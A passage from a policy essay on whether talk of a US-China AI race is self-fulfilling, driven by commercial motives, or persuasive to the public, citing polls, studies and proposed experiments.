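Some critics go further and claim that talking about a race helps cause it. Their reasoning depends on the security dilemma, an old idea in international relations. A country that arms to defend itself can't prove that defence is its only purpose. Its rival sees the weapons, fears an attack and arms too, which the first country takes as confirmation that it was right to worry. Both end up less safe, even if neither meant to attack.

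AI could make the dilemma worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that inspectors can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. A data centre that runs hospital software can also run hacking tools. With so little reliable information, governments have to rely more on what the other side's leaders say. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

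Essays in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, share this concern. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they argue that the framing's accuracy matters less than its potential to become self-fulfilling.

Talk of a race with China might lead Beijing to spend more, and might also weaken people in both countries who argue for caution. Transformer offers some evidence of the second effect. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting complained that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In Washington the following spring, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for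 appearing with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation. These are only two incidents, and a Chinese speaker at an international meeting has reasons to blame the Americans.

To show that race talk speeds China up, researchers would need to find Chinese decisions that followed American statements and that officials attributed to those statements. Examples would be starting a secret national project, dropping a safety rule, or putting the country's chips under central control. Researchers would also have to separate the effects of American statements from those of American actions. The American chip controls of 2022, for instance, gave China a reason to build its own chips, and would have done so even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race. The best evidence would be records of what Chinese leaders said to each other, which outsiders may not see for decades.

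The public record gives only modest support to the claim that race talk produces races. American alarm began in 2017 in response to a Chinese plan, so the talk did not come first. China launched its AI+ Initiative a month after Trump's Action Plan but still left AGI out of it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observed that American rhetoric had moved towards a race but did not think that one had begun. Rendall, writing with both of them in October 2026, still found it far from clear that one was under way. If race talk quickly produced races, nine years of it should have left clearer signs. In the same month that Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins, he and Xi agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

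The Soviet germ programme is nonetheless a reason to take the claim seriously. Ken Alibek and his colleagues kept working in the false belief that America had continued its own programme. Chinese officials might react similarly if they believe that America is about to gain permanent dominance.

If China did begin to race, the persistence premise would be true whatever had caused the race, and an American government couldn't undo that by regretting its speeches. The self-fulfilling claim is therefore mainly about how leaders should talk now, and is much less helpful for deciding what to do once a race has started.

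### The motive objection and the replies to it

Defenders of the China-race argument can answer that a claim may be true even if the people making it benefit from it. The Army's and Navy's forecasts of Soviet missiles were self-interested but also the most accurate, and Nvidia may likewise be right about export controls.

Many people who believe the US and China are in an AI race have no AI to sell. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Jason Matheny, whom Transformer links to the early work on export controls, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Someone can also accept most of the race story and want more limits. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees a barely controlled race between the two superpowers and is troubled that nobody is regulating it.

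*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by Yujia He and Richard Heeks, also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on profit. It reviews academic and policy writing and traces the idea of an AI cold war largely to "securitisation", or treating a subject as a matter of national security. Officials treat AI this way because the same system can have civilian and military uses. The concern is reasonable even if it leads some of them to exaggerate.

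Racing also follows fairly naturally from beliefs that many experts sincerely hold. Amadori and colleagues sorted experts' public statements about AI into three doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, AI that improves itself turns a small lead into an unbeatable one, and its owner can then easily disarm every rival. Someone who believed this would want the more trustworthy country to get there first. The doctrine may be wrong, but it rests on claims about technology, and critics have to answer those claims whatever they think of the people making them. One critique, Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, begins by granting that the competition is real and Washington's strategic concerns are genuine.

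The critics have interests too, and ignoring every interested party would leave almost no one to listen to. AI Now campaigns for the antitrust and privacy rules that companies oppose by citing competition with China. Transformer's article publicises a paper that the article's author and editor helped to write. The Chinese government benefits when Western academics call the race a fiction.

Anyone can read a Chinese regulation, so it matters little who first pointed it out. But a speaker's motive matters when outsiders can't check the evidence, as with claims about a company's unreleased models or Altman's 2017 story of a secret Chinese AGI project. It is sensible to discount such claims until someone else confirms them.

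A better study of motive would compare people who have something to gain with people who don't. The Trump administration received more than 10,000 public comments on its AI Action Plan. Researchers could record who wrote each one, whether it mentioned China and whether it asked for fewer limits. The critics would have a stronger case if companies that expected new rules mentioned China far more often than universities and trade unions did, while self-interest would explain much less if everyone mentioned it equally often.

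### Whether it persuades

Most Americans seem willing to accept slower AI development. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue his commission's work. AI Now counts the project among the main promoters of the race story.

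In a Pew survey that spring, 77% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of China, though the share who called it an enemy had fallen from 42% to 33% in a year. If both this poll and Gallup's 80% were accurate, at least 57% of Americans disliked China and also wanted rules for AI. Disliking China evidently doesn't stop people from wanting such rules. But both polls are older than the 2026 arguments over a slowdown, and Gallup asked about delay without mentioning that China might benefit from it. Some of the 80% might have answered differently if it had.

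Only an experiment can show how many people the China-race argument turns against a limit. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came fairly close to testing this in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. They randomly gave people different short texts, including one that urged the country to stay ahead of China in AI and another that warned of the dangers of an arms race. People who read the warning were more inclined to favour cooperating with China than investing in military AI. But Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask about safety rules, so they didn't test whether the argument reduces support for limits.

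No published experiment seems to have measured how much the China argument lowers support for limits on AI or embryo research. Researchers could run a cheap one by asking one group whether companies should have to test powerful models before releasing them, and asking a second group the same question after telling them that China has no such rule and might get ahead. A third group should read a different objection, such as higher prices, before answering, because almost any objection will lower support for a rule a little. The difference between the second and third groups would show how much of the effect came from mentioning China.

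Companies have mostly used the argument in Congress, and even a good experiment on voters might reveal little about its effect there. A lobbyist needs to convince only a few senators, who may care more about donors or military bases in their states than about national polls. Votes are also a poor measure of persuasion, because a senator who cites China may already have opposed the bill. The most informative cases would be legislators who had publicly supported a limit, then withdrew their support and gave China as the reason.
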